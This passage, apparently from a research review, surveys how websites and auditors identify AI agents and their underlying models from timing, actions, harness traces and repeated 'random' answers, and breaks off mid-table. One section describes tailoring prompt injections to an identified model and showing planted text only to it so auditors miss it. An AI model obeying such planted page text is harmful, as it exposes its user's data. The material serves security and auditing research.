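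Timing is another clue. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site: 72 by 12 human participants, 432 by scripted bots and 216 by agents. The median visit, from first request to last, took 4 seconds for a bot, 39 for a person and 44 for an agent. Agents paused longest between requests, with a median of 3.2 seconds against 0.6 for people and 0.4 for bots. Xu and Li consider such timings unreliable because a script can add delays. People varied most from visit to visit in how much they clicked, scrolled and typed, while bots were generally the most repetitive and agents often fell in between.

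Repetition also exposes bots in online games, where people run programs to gather virtual gold, which they sell for real money. *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) studied records from the company behind a major online role-playing game and found that bots keep repeating the tasks that earn gold. Its detector reached 96% accuracy on the company's list of banned accounts, so that figure partly measures agreement with the company's earlier decisions, including any mistaken bans. Detectors based on a single habit are easy to escape. For example, *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles* (2015) notes that a method based on how players team up may miss bots that play alone.

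Web-browsing agents don't fit well into either the human or the bot category. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to separate humans from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors classed 30%, 35% and 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth classed them all as bots. After retraining with a third category for agents, the detectors recognised every agent session.

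The detectors recognized the agents by traces of Playwright, the software library that carried out Claude's actions. Playwright clicks without first moving the cursor to the target and scrolls without the signals that a mouse wheel produces. The detectors still caught every agent when the researchers replayed real people's cursor paths, and they did not need the features meant to capture the model's pauses for thought. The perfect score is good evidence that a site can detect Playwright, but weak evidence that it can detect a language model, because the researchers had simulated their bots and an ordinary script that uses Playwright would probably leave similar traces. Xu and Li did use real scripts, some of them running through the same tools as the agents. Two of their four classifiers mistook about 13% of bot visits for agent visits, while the best one made no mistakes.

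### Fourteen models on two websites

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assume in *Known By Their Actions* that a site's owner already knows the visitor is an agent and wants to know which model it uses. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two versions of Gemini and nine open-weight models. All ran in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model a screenshot and carries out the action the model chooses. The 1,050 tasks involved answering two sets of questions using Wikipedia and finding products on Amazon that matched two sets of descriptions.

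A script in each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolls and page changes, timed to the millisecond. The researchers ignored network addresses and browser details, which visitors can fake. They reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the time before the first action, how widely the clicks were scattered and how often the agent reversed its scrolling. Their best classifier, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

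The abstract's figure of "up to 96% F1" is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Macro F1 over all 14 models was 0.79 and 0.75 on the two Wikipedia sets and 0.74 and 0.73 on the two Amazon sets. Guessing would give about 0.07. The lowest F1 for any model was 0.45.

Most of the errors here do not come from confusing close relatives, although those were the hardest chess engines to tell apart. When Lugoloobi and colleagues merged the 14 models into ten families, the average score rose by only one to three points. Skill doesn't explain the results either. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of Wikipedia questions correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. The correlation between accuracy and F1 was 0.14, though 14 models are too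 few to rule out a modest link. Failure can also make a model easy to recognise. UI-TARS habitually ran to the limit of 40 turns, finishing only 10 of the 75 questions.

The classifier needed a fairly long record, as these averages over the four task sets show:

| Events observed | Macro F1 | Models with an F1 of at least 0.5 (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
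| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13.0 |
| Whole session | 0.75 | 13.8 |

A single decision can produce many events because the script logs each key press. A 20-letter search adds about 20 events but reflects one choice of what to search for. The researchers trained this classifier on whole sessions, and one trained on short excerpts might do better early in a session.

In an open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13 and checked whether it could separate the missing model's sessions from those of the known models. The AUROC was above 0.60 for most models, which is not much better than guessing. It was highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84 on one Wikipedia set. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify in the closed-set test, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets. A score below 0.5 means that its sessions looked more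 like a known model's than the known models' own sessions did.

This probably happens because the classifier learns only the boundaries it needs to separate the models in its training data. Suppose one of its trees assigns sessions with pauses longer than four seconds to one of those models. A new model that pauses for ten seconds would fall well inside that region, and the classifier would confidently misidentify it. If the new model had been in the training data, its ten-second pauses would have made it easy to recognise.

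### Timing and choice of action

Lugoloobi and colleagues used SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its input features, to measure what influenced the classifier. It relied mostly on timing, especially how much the pauses varied, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action.

A web-browsing model pauses between actions to process a new screenshot and generate its next instruction, often after some reasoning. The pauses are longer for large models and for models that reason at length. They recur throughout a session, so even modest differences add up. The choice of action often reveals less about which model is running, because the task determines it. For example, every model looking for a product on Amazon has to use the search box.

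The pauses also depend on the computers that run the model. The researchers tested the effect of serving software by running three open-weight models with two programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on sessions from one program and tested on the other scored 0.83 to 0.84, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. The software therefore made only a limited difference, but the researchers did not vary the type of processor or the location of the servers. In the main experiment, they ran nine models on their own hardware and used five through commercial services. Some of the apparent difference in pace between models may come from their providers, and a user who switched providers might appear to have switched models.

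In the same experiment, the classifier scored 0.70 and 0.73 using only the agents' actions when trained on one serving program and tested on the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.80 using only timing. Click positions, the share of clicks that land on links and the share of key presses that are Enter or arrow keys all help to distinguish models. The action-only scores are the most direct evidence on whether decisions alone identify a web agent, and they are modest for a choice among three candidates.

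### Random delays and a prescribed procedure

A user who wants to hide an agent's model could add a random delay before each of its actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tried this, a classifier trained on ordinary sessions became much less accurate. Its accuracy largely recovered on all four task sets after they retrained it on delayed sessions. The retrained classifier relied more on where and what the agents clicked, but it also used the timing information that remained.

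Random delays hide the length of a single pause much better than they hide the average of many pauses. A delay drawn uniformly from zero to five seconds has a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, which is enough to obscure a one-second difference between two models in a single pause. But over 50 pauses, the error in the average shrinks to about 0.2 seconds, and the difference becomes detectable again. The delays also add an average of 2.5 seconds to each action.

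The second defence was to tell every model to work in the same way. The instructions were to begin with one concise search, inspect the results in order, check the requirements on product pages, avoid unnecessary revisits, take one action at a time and stop after adding the best product to the cart. The researchers tested this on one Amazon task set with four open-weight models in a second harness, Browser Use.

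| Classifier trained on | Macro F1, ordinary instructions | Macro F1, prescribed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Prescribed procedure | – | 0.955 |
| An equal mix of both | 0.889 | 0.910 |

Guessing among four models gives 0.25, so the procedure removed most of the original classifier's advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on sessions that followed the procedure did slightly better than the original had done on ordinary sessions. Perhaps the procedure made each model more consistent from one task to the next without making the models more like each other.

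Both defences therefore depend on the observer having no examples of the defended behaviour. Anyone can generate examples if the harness and its instructions are public. A private procedure that changes often would make identification harder, but only if the model follows it.

### Other harnesses, tasks and sites

The main results come from a single harness, so Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether they carry over by running six of the models in both Midscene.js and Browser Use. Browser Use gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. The table shows macro F1, on which random guessing would score about 0.17.

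| Trained on | Wikipedia, tested on Midscene.js | Wikipedia, tested on Browser Use | Amazon, tested on Midscene.js | Amazon, tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A classifier trained in either Midscene.js or Browser Use was useless in the other harness. Fujikawa and colleagues had found that models stayed distinct across 12 harnesses, but those were all variants of one design. Midscene.js and Browser Use are separate designs, and the differences between them outweighed the differences between models. The same problem arises with coding agents.

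Training on both harnesses restored scores to between 0.74 and 0.81, but the classifier may have learned 12 separate patterns, one for each combination of model and harness, rather than one pattern per model that holds in both harnesses. If so, it would need new examples for every new harness.

The patterns also depend on the task. Classifiers trained on one of the two sets of Wikipedia questions scored 0.75 to 0.79 on that set but only 0.41 and 0.50 on the other. The cross-set scores for Amazon were 0.53 and 0.56. When a classifier was trained on one website and tested on the other, the scores fell to 0.30 and 0.26. Training on both sets from a site brought scores back to between 0.71 and 0.81.

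The classifier identified one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with an F1 of 0.97 on a set of Wikipedia questions after training on that set, but with an F1 of 0.02 after training on a different set. A model's browsing habits are unlikely to change so completely between two sets of questions about the same website. Some of the 0.97 may reflect a condition that differed between the two rounds of recording, such as how busy the server was.

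These limits matter less to someone who only wants to identify visitors to one site, because they can run the candidate models there and record them. Collecting all the sessions in the study took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for commercial models, and retraining the classifier takes about three seconds. They would have to repeat the work for new models and harnesses, and the study's leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, already have successors.

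### Agent products and encrypted traffic

Other researchers have tried to identify the agent product, meaning the model together with its harness and browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven products book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website, and ran each product 1,000 times. The products included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks.

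The classifier separated the seven products and the humans with an F1 of 0.999 using only typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour. It scored 0.82 using browser details such as screen size and fonts, because several products shared the same details when they ran on the same computer. Much of the behavioural evidence came from programming choices. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when it reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern, an open-source agent, inserted long text directly and typed only the last 20 characters. None of the seven moved the mouse continuously between clicks. A software update could change any of these behaviours without changing the model.

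Scores dropped on unfamiliar tasks, as they did with Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier. When Wang and colleagues trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third, the F1 for behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, so these details are more useful than their score on their own suggests.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that harnesses leave marks of their own. The team, which is separate from the one that studied game bots, ran three open-source agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, along with three commercial agents on their makers' models. A classifier that combined request timing, network details and page behaviour identified all six agents without error, but the test was small, with only 30 runs per agent through the same few pages.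 Since the three open-source agents shared a model, the differences between them must have come from their software. AutoGen, for instance, had the longest gaps between actions, probably because it calls the model before each one.

A site may be able to identify an agent without observing its behaviour. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) told six web agents apart using network and browser details from a single request. They also found that features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. For example, Kang and colleagues report that Browser Use imitates some details of an ordinary browser, yet 89% of its requests contain combinations of values that no real browser sends.

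An eavesdropper can learn something about an agent from encrypted traffic, because encryption hides the content of messages but not their size and timing. For *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded the traffic between users and 50 specialised agents, such as assistants for literature searches or medical diagnosis. An agent that searches the web and then summarises the results produces two bursts of data, while one that generates an image produces a wait followed by a large download. A neural network trained on the number of packets and the amount of data in each slice of time identified the agent with an F1 of 0.87. When the traffic could also come from unfamiliar agents, the median F1 for the 50 known ones stayed above 0.80. These agents do different jobs, which makes them much easier to tell apart than 14 models doing the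 same job.

### Access control and targeted attacks

Site owners may want to know what is visiting so that they can admit an agent shopping for a customer, block a script that submits junk, or charge AI companies for reading their articles. Xu and Li argue for admitting agents because language models cost money to run. This makes it expensive to flood a site with agents, while a script can do it almost for free. They propose a reading test to prove that a visitor is using a language model. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, and two simple scripts answered 21% and 4%.

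None of these purposes requires knowing the model. A site that wants to charge or block a company needs to know who operates the agent, and many operators can use the same model. A cryptographic signature would identify the operator far more reliably than behaviour. Web Bot Auth is one such system, but it is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that don't take part. Behaviour is useful mainly as a fallback for agents that don't identify themselves. Before the release of Precursor, Wang and colleagues tested agents with Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots turned on. Only Manus, which openly identifies itself, failed to complete the tasks.

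Some site owners might still want to exclude a particular model, for legal or competitive reasons. At present accuracy, they would also block visits from other models. Suppose that the unwanted model accounts for 20 of a site's 1,000 agent visits, and that a classifier catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would block 15 visits from the unwanted model and about 20 from other models. The classifier may also need 50 to 100 events to identify a model, and by then the agent may have read what it came for.

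Knowing which model runs an agent can help an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone plants text on a page in the hope that a visiting agent will treat it as an instruction, for example to reveal its user's data. Models differ in which injections work on them, so an attacker who has identified the model can choose attacks that exploit its known weaknesses (Zychlinski, 2025, *A Whole New World*). Lugoloobi and colleagues add that the site could show the planted text only to that model, so an auditor who checked the page with another model would see nothing wrong. They also describe pages designed to make an expensive model reason at length, which would run up the user's bill.

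Misidentifying the model harms an attacker much less than it harms a shop. If the classifier is wrong, the injection probably fails and the attacker waits for the next visitor. A macro F1 of 0.75 is therefore more useful for attack than for access control. How much an attacker gains from identifying the model is uncertain, because Lugoloobi and colleagues describe these attacks without carrying them out, and an attacker could instead show every agent an injection that works on many models.

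Identifying the agent can also expose its user. Zhang and colleagues inferred a person's line of work, out of 12 categories, from the mix of specialised agents in their traffic. For 49 real participants, the correct category was among the top three guesses 69% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They warn that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could reveal a medical condition in the same way.

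## Identifying the model behind a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by searching its files, editing them and running commands. The user can usually watch every step in a terminal, which gives a much fuller record than the clicks a website collects. But the model normally runs on another company's servers, so a reseller could advertise an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. The agent's behaviour might be the customer's only evidence of the switch.

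An investigator can use that evidence passively or actively. In the passive approach, the investigator looks for habits in existing traces, which is the only option once the agent is no longer available. In the active approach, the investigator gives the agent small tasks that different models tend to handle differently.

### Signatures in finished work

Sometimes only the agent's finished work is available. Developers on the code-hosting site GitHub propose changes through pull requests, which contain the new code, a description and short notes called commit messages. Many developers submit an agent's work from their own accounts, so the account name doesn't show who wrote it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reported a classifier trained on 33,580 pull requests from five products, with an average F1 of 97.2%, weighted by each product's number of pull requests.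 OpenAI's Codex supplied 65% of them, and the classifier found only 57% of those from Claude Code, the rarest product.

Part of this success came from deliberate signatures, since some products add a line naming themselves to each commit message. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) removed these lines and every other mention of a product's name, and still reached a weighted F1 of 0.957 and a macro F1 of 0.840. With the signatures included, 55% of GitHub Copilot's commit messages had seemed to run over several lines, but only 2% did once they were removed.

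The code contributed little. On a sample more evenly balanced across products, the new code alone gave an F1 of 0.589, while the descriptions and commit messages gave 0.890. These products are therefore recognisable mainly from how they write about a change, which their makers can alter with a line of instructions. Each product may also run several models. To learn about the model, an investigator needs the steps that led to the code.

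### Recurring procedures in old traces

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) studied public traces of ten agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agents' models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and several versions of Claude. The paper's software, ProcGrep, reduces each trace to a string of basic actions, such as searching the project, reading or editing a file, or running a test, and then looks for recurring chains of actions.

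To find them, ProcGrep uses byte-pair encoding, a compression method that also splits text into units for language models. The method counts every pair of neighbouring actions in all the traces, merges the most common pair into one new item wherever it occurs, and then repeats the process. For example, if edit–test is the most common pair, the trace "search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit" becomes "search, read, edit–test, edit–test, submit". A later round may merge the two edit–test items into one longer procedure. Oderinwale stopped at a vocabulary of 192 items because a score for how well the vocabulary clusters traces by agent peaked there. Choosing the size this way may have slightly inflated the later accuracy.

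A classifier trained on these procedures identified the right agent for 85.7% of unseen traces, compared with 11.1% for guessing. That guessing rate corresponds to nine candidates, so Oderinwale may have left one of the ten agents out of this test. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points when no task appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier was not matching particular bugs with particular agents. The web-agent classifiers did far worse on new questions, but ProcGrep's new tasks were all repairs to Python projects.

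Oderinwale found GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the hardest agents to tell apart, with F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.30. Those scores are consistent with the overall accuracy of 85.7% only if the classifier made almost no mistakes about the other agents.

Some of the accuracy comes from recognising the harness. Most of the agents ran in the SWE-agent harness, but three each had their own. One of these, Agentless, follows the same 13 steps whatever the task. Another, Moatless, goes straight from an edit to submitting its answer at nearly 16 times the baseline rate. A classifier can identify such agents without learning anything about their models.

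As a rough calculation, suppose there were nine candidates and the classifier recognised all 900 traces from the three unusual harnesses. To reach 85.7% overall, it would still have to be right about 78% of the time on the six agents that shared SWE-agent, where guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Model habits are the most likely explanation for most of that difference, although SWE-agent itself changed between the earliest and latest of these models.

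### Model habits and harness habits

Oderinwale also compared the agents' mixes of procedures using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. The divergence was 0.533 between the same model in two harnesses, 0.518 between models from different generations of one family, and 0.250 between a model and a second model trained on its traces. On this evidence, changing the harness alters an agent's behaviour about as much as replacing its model with an older or newer one from the same family. But the harness figure appears to rest on one comparison, between Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent and Claude 3.5 in Agentless, and Agentless follows a fixed procedure that leaves the model little to decide. The divergence between the same model in two ordinary harnesses would probably be smaller.

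The way an agent fails can depend more on the harness than on the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, one model finished with a solution that failed the tests 6 times and the other 8 times, but neither did so in Goose or OpenCode. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while changing the model altered that figure by at most a factor of 1.3. Some of the difference between harnesses comes from the experiment's settings, because Goose and OpenHands stopped after 40 turns and OpenCode had only a time limit.

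Other habits depend on the model. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared two recent models, each in a plain command-line harness and in its maker's harness. The table shows how the agents edited and read files.

| Model | Harness | Edits with the harness's editing tool | Edits by Python script | Reads with the harness's reading tool |
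|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain | 37.0% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 92.4% | 0.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.5% | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 30.9% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 almost completely changed how it edited files when Claude Code gave it special tools. GPT-5.5 mostly kept writing short Python scripts to change files, even though Codex gave it an editing tool. An investigator who knew only how Opus edits in one harness would not recognise it in the other, but GPT-5.5's scripts would be a useful clue in both.

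User settings also affect an agent's behavior. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high, its average number of actions per task rose from 24 to 43, but the share spent reading files rose only from 26.4% to 27.5%. Proportions are therefore safer evidence of a model's identity than counts.

Their main test used 134,329 traces from 111 combinations of model, harness and settings, and described each combination by eight numbers. Four were the shares of exploring, reading, writing and testing. The other four concerned order and variety, such as how often the agent stopped without testing its last change. Badertdinov and Golubev split the 413 projects into two halves, computed a profile for each combination in each half, and matched every profile with the most similar one from the other half. The match was correct 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% for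 guessing.

This is close to ProcGrep's accuracy, but each profile averaged about 600 traces, whereas ProcGrep judged one trace at a time. The combinations also hadn't all attempted the same tasks, which Badertdinov and Golubev warn may have made them easier to match. A better-controlled test covered 16 combinations that had all worked on the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. Matching profiles from three of the languages to profiles from the other two was correct 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

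Skill doesn't explain these differences. In 60 pairs of models that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other, every pair differed reliably on at least two of six measures of working style. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed that much only 6.4% of the time.

A coding agent's success depends mainly on the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates that the model accounts for 81% of the variation in coding agents' ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The study covered only ten models and ten harnesses, so the model's true share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. A harness can evidently have a large effect on how an agent works but a much smaller effect on how often it succeeds.

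The behaviour maps made by Fujikawa and colleagues may offer a way to account for the harness. Each coordinate is the log probability an agent assigns to one recorded action, minus its average log probability over all the recorded actions. Subtracting the average removes the agent's overall confidence and leaves its relative preference for each action. Researchers can place a new agent on the map without running it on any task.

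Adding a component to the harness, such as a step for reasoning before each action, shifts a model's position on the map. Fujikawa and colleagues measured the shift each component caused alone, then added the shifts to predict the effect of two components together. On customer-service tasks, the predicted and actual shifts had nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.90, and nearly the same length. The cosine was 0.81 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on the simulated household chores. A researcher could estimate a model's position in a harness it had never used, if the harness combined components whose shifts had already been measured.

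A model's position on the map partly reflects its skill. The researchers used the coordinates alone to predict models' success rates on household chores, with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 when they used model size. The map leaves out commercial models whose providers withhold their probabilities.

### Traits that hold across tasks

For commercial models, researchers can instead look for habits that persist across tasks and harnesses. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 public traces of coding, web browsing, customer service, research and other work. They removed unusable traces, limited how many came from any one combination of model, task and harness, and analysed the remaining 27,803, which came from 80 models in 50 harnesses.

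They measured 318 features of each trace. Of these, 211 described actions, such as the share of steps that involve planning or how often an edit follows a plan. The other 107 described the agent's wording, such as how often it wrote "we". To separate the model's contribution from its circumstances, they fitted an equation to each feature:

feature value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remaining variation.

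They then subtracted the estimated task and harness effects. For example, if agents plan in 30% of their steps in one harness and 20% in another, whichever model they use, the adjustment removes that ten-point difference. A model that ran mostly in the first harness then doesn't appear more inclined to plan because of it. The equation has to include the model effect even though the researchers subtract only the other two. Otherwise, if one model supplied most of a harness's traces, the estimated harness effect would include that model's habits.

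Each feature then had to pass three tests:

- **Stability:** When the researchers split a model's traces on one task into two random halves, the halves had to give similar averages (a reliability of at least 0.7). This left 179 features.
- **Consistency:** Models that scored high on one task also had to tend to score high on others (an average correlation of at least 0.3). This left 118.
- **Discrimination:** At least 10% of the variation between traces had to come from differences between models. This left 79.

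The surviving features formed six groups, two about actions and four about wording. One group is planfulness, the tendency to state a plan at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 scored highest on it, and GPT-5.1 and o3 were among the lowest. Another is energy, the researchers' term for the tendency to narrate one's own work with phrases like "let me check". The Claude 4.0 to 4.5 models scored high on it, and GPT-5.6 scored low.

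Zhao and colleagues did not try to identify models from their traits, but their figures can be used to estimate how hard it would be. Differences between models account for 24% of the variation in how much an agent plans, so a single trace is weak evidence of which model produced it. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, the model's share rises to 76% for the average of ten traces and 90% for thirty, if the traces cover a similar mix of work. This helps explain how eight numbers can identify one combination out of 111 when each profile is based on hundreds of traces.

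The labels behind the action features are less reliable. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned them, and its agreement with a human on a sample of 56 steps was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also used any reasoning the trace contained. Nearly all of OpenAI's models scored low on planning, perhaps partly because OpenAI doesn't release their raw reasoning and their plans were missing from the traces.

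The traits also vary with release date. Newer models tended to score higher on planning (a correlation of 0.42) and lower on writing as if working alongside the reader (−0.68). Part of any model's profile is therefore shared with other models from the same period, which makes them harder to tell apart.

### Three pairs of repair tasks

An investigator who can run the agent can create revealing situations instead of waiting for them. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, a test customers can use to check which model a service is running. (This is a different team from the one that studied FP-Agent.) LIDAR consists of three pairs of small repair tasks. The two tasks in each pair ask for the same repair but differ in one condition, and the agent does each in a new session with a fresh copy of the files.

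In the RECOVER pair, a small file contains a buggy function that should check whether a number is even. The instructions tell the agent to run the test script, then fix the function and confirm that the tests pass. In version A, the script works normally. In version B, the first run stops with an error message saying that the problem is temporary and that it is safe to try again. Every later run works normally.

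An agent that meets the error might run the script again, open the script to find out what went wrong, change the command, or repair the function before returning to the tests. Agents that respond differently may all finish with the same correct function and passing tests, so the final code would not distinguish them. LIDAR records which of these things the agent did and in what order. It also records whether the agent met the error at all, because an agent that never ran the script provides no evidence of how it handles a failure.

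Wang and colleagues keep the results from both versions instead of just the difference between them. The difference would be zero both for an agent that opens the script in both versions and for one that opens it in neither.

The other two pairs work the same way. In VERIFY, the agent fixes a function that mishandles blank text, and version B adds an instruction to run the tests before finishing. In RESOLVE, the agent has to convert usernames to lower case without changing the tests. In version B, one of the tests wrongly requires capital letters to stay, so the agent must choose between the instructions and the test.

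### From six sessions to a name

The six sessions together make one sample, which LIDAR turns into 272 numbers. The first 144 describe what happened in particular versions of the tasks:

- 23 cover the state of the task, such as whether the agent left its last edit untested.
- 47 cover the checks it made.
- 58 cover what it said about its plans and results, including whether it reported a success that no test had confirmed.
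- 16 cover the order of its actions.

The remaining 128 summarise all six sessions, with 68 averages and 60 standard deviations of measures such as how often the agent used each type of action. LIDAR ignores file paths and model names. It also ignores response times, which provided much of the evidence about web-browsing agents.

Beforehand, Wang and colleagues collected 15 reference samples from each candidate model in the same harness. LIDAR compares the unknown sample with these using the squared Mahalanobis distance,

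d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the unknown sample's list of numbers, m is a reference point, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies between samples of the same model and which features vary together.

The covariance matrix keeps the method from counting one habit several times. Suppose two features, such as the number of tests run and the number of test results read, each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the unknown sample is one unit above the reference on both, d² is only 1.05, because the features usually rise together. If it is one unit above on the first and one below on the second, d² is 20, because samples from that model almost never show that combination.

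The reference points are the model's 15 samples, each moved three-quarters of the way towards their average, which reduces the influence of any one odd run. Each candidate's score is

score = ln [average of exp(−d² / 2t) over the candidate's reference points],

with t set to 4. A reference point at a squared distance of 8 adds 0.37 to the sum behind the average, and one at 24 adds only 0.05, so the nearest points count most. LIDAR names the candidate with the highest score.

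### How often LIDAR was right

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, in three harnesses. For comparison, they ran three existing methods that identify models from their text. The table gives the percentage of samples named correctly when every model had references, then the results of a harder test that included models without references.

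| Harness | LIDAR, all models known | Best text-based method | Known models accepted and named correctly | Unknown models wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% | 79.6% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% | 80.3% |

In the harder test, 16 models had references. A second classifier was trained on four more models to recognize unfamiliar samples, and another four served as the unknowns in the final test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of known models named correctly and the share of unknown ones rejected. The test was demanding because the unknown models came from the same families as the known ones, but four models are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

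These figures can justify a suspicion but are too weak to prove it. Suppose a customer audits a service through OpenCode, and the reseller has swapped the advertised model for one without references. The audit fails to confirm the reseller's claim at least 85% of the time, but it also fails to confirm 24% of honest claims. One failed audit multiplies the odds of a swap by about 3.5, which would raise an initial suspicion of 1% to 3.4%. Repeated audits would add evidence, unless something else, such as a change in the provider's hidden instructions, made them all fail for the same reason.

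### The behaviours that carry the evidence

No single habit identifies a model. Wang and colleagues divided the gap between the right model's score and its closest rival's into contributions from groups of related features. The largest group typically supplied only 10 to 12% of the feature evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. Features describing the order and repetition of steps together accounted for about 28% of the total. The agent's choice of commands, decisions about the task and comments also contributed.

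Three sessions from the first version of VERIFY show how the models' behavior can differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked up where else the project used the function, ran the tests, and explained itself along the way.

RESOLVE, the task in which the instructions conflict with the test, was the most informative. Removing it lowered average accuracy in OpenCode and OpenHands from 95.1% to 88.2%, while removing RECOVER or VERIFY lowered it by about three points each. The 128 summary numbers alone gave 93.5% accuracy, so most of the evidence of identity remains even when LIDAR cannot link actions to sessions. The researchers did not report accuracy without the features that describe the agent's comments, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from decisions alone.

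### New references for every harness

LIDAR translates each harness's records into the same 272 features, but Wang and colleagues built separate references for each harness and did not test whether references from one would work in another. The web-browsing results, where classifiers trained in one harness were useless in the other, suggest they may not. The features and settings did carry over. The researchers chose them using OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied them unchanged to mini-swe-agent with new references and got 96.3%.

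Fifteen reference samples require 90 agent sessions for each model in each harness. Using nine samples would save 36 of those sessions and lower average accuracy by only about one point. The auditor needs new references whenever a provider releases a new model, and possibly when a harness changes substantially.

Wang and colleagues also did not test a service that sends different steps to different models, or one that deliberately imitates the advertised model. They assume that the customer runs the harness and knows which one it is. Someone who buys a complete coding service, with the harness hidden on the seller's servers, would not know which references to collect.

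## Identifying a model from the answers it gives

Many customers use a language model only through a chat service, so its answers may be their only evidence of which model they are using. An answer is also a decision, because at each step the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. The model's policy is then the distribution of answers it gives to each question.

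People who say that two answers came from "the same model" may mean any of four things:

- The models belong to the same family, which means they share an ancestor, as the versions of Meta's Llama do.
- They are the same version, such as Llama 3.1 70B.
- The answers came from the same endpoint, which is one deployed service with its own hidden instructions, settings and computers.
- The models have the same weights, number for number.

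Evidence for one of these claims often fails to support another.

### One word, asked many times

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own bias. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) repeatedly asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

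Bruckner gave 165 models ten such requests, including a random colour, a random city and a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of request and language 30 times. In a typical combination, the most common answer appeared 71% of the time.

To check whether a service runs the model it claims to run, an auditor compares its answers with answers from a trusted source of that model. Suppose the auditor asks both for a random number from 1 to 10 and gets the following answers.

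| Answer | Claimed model | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
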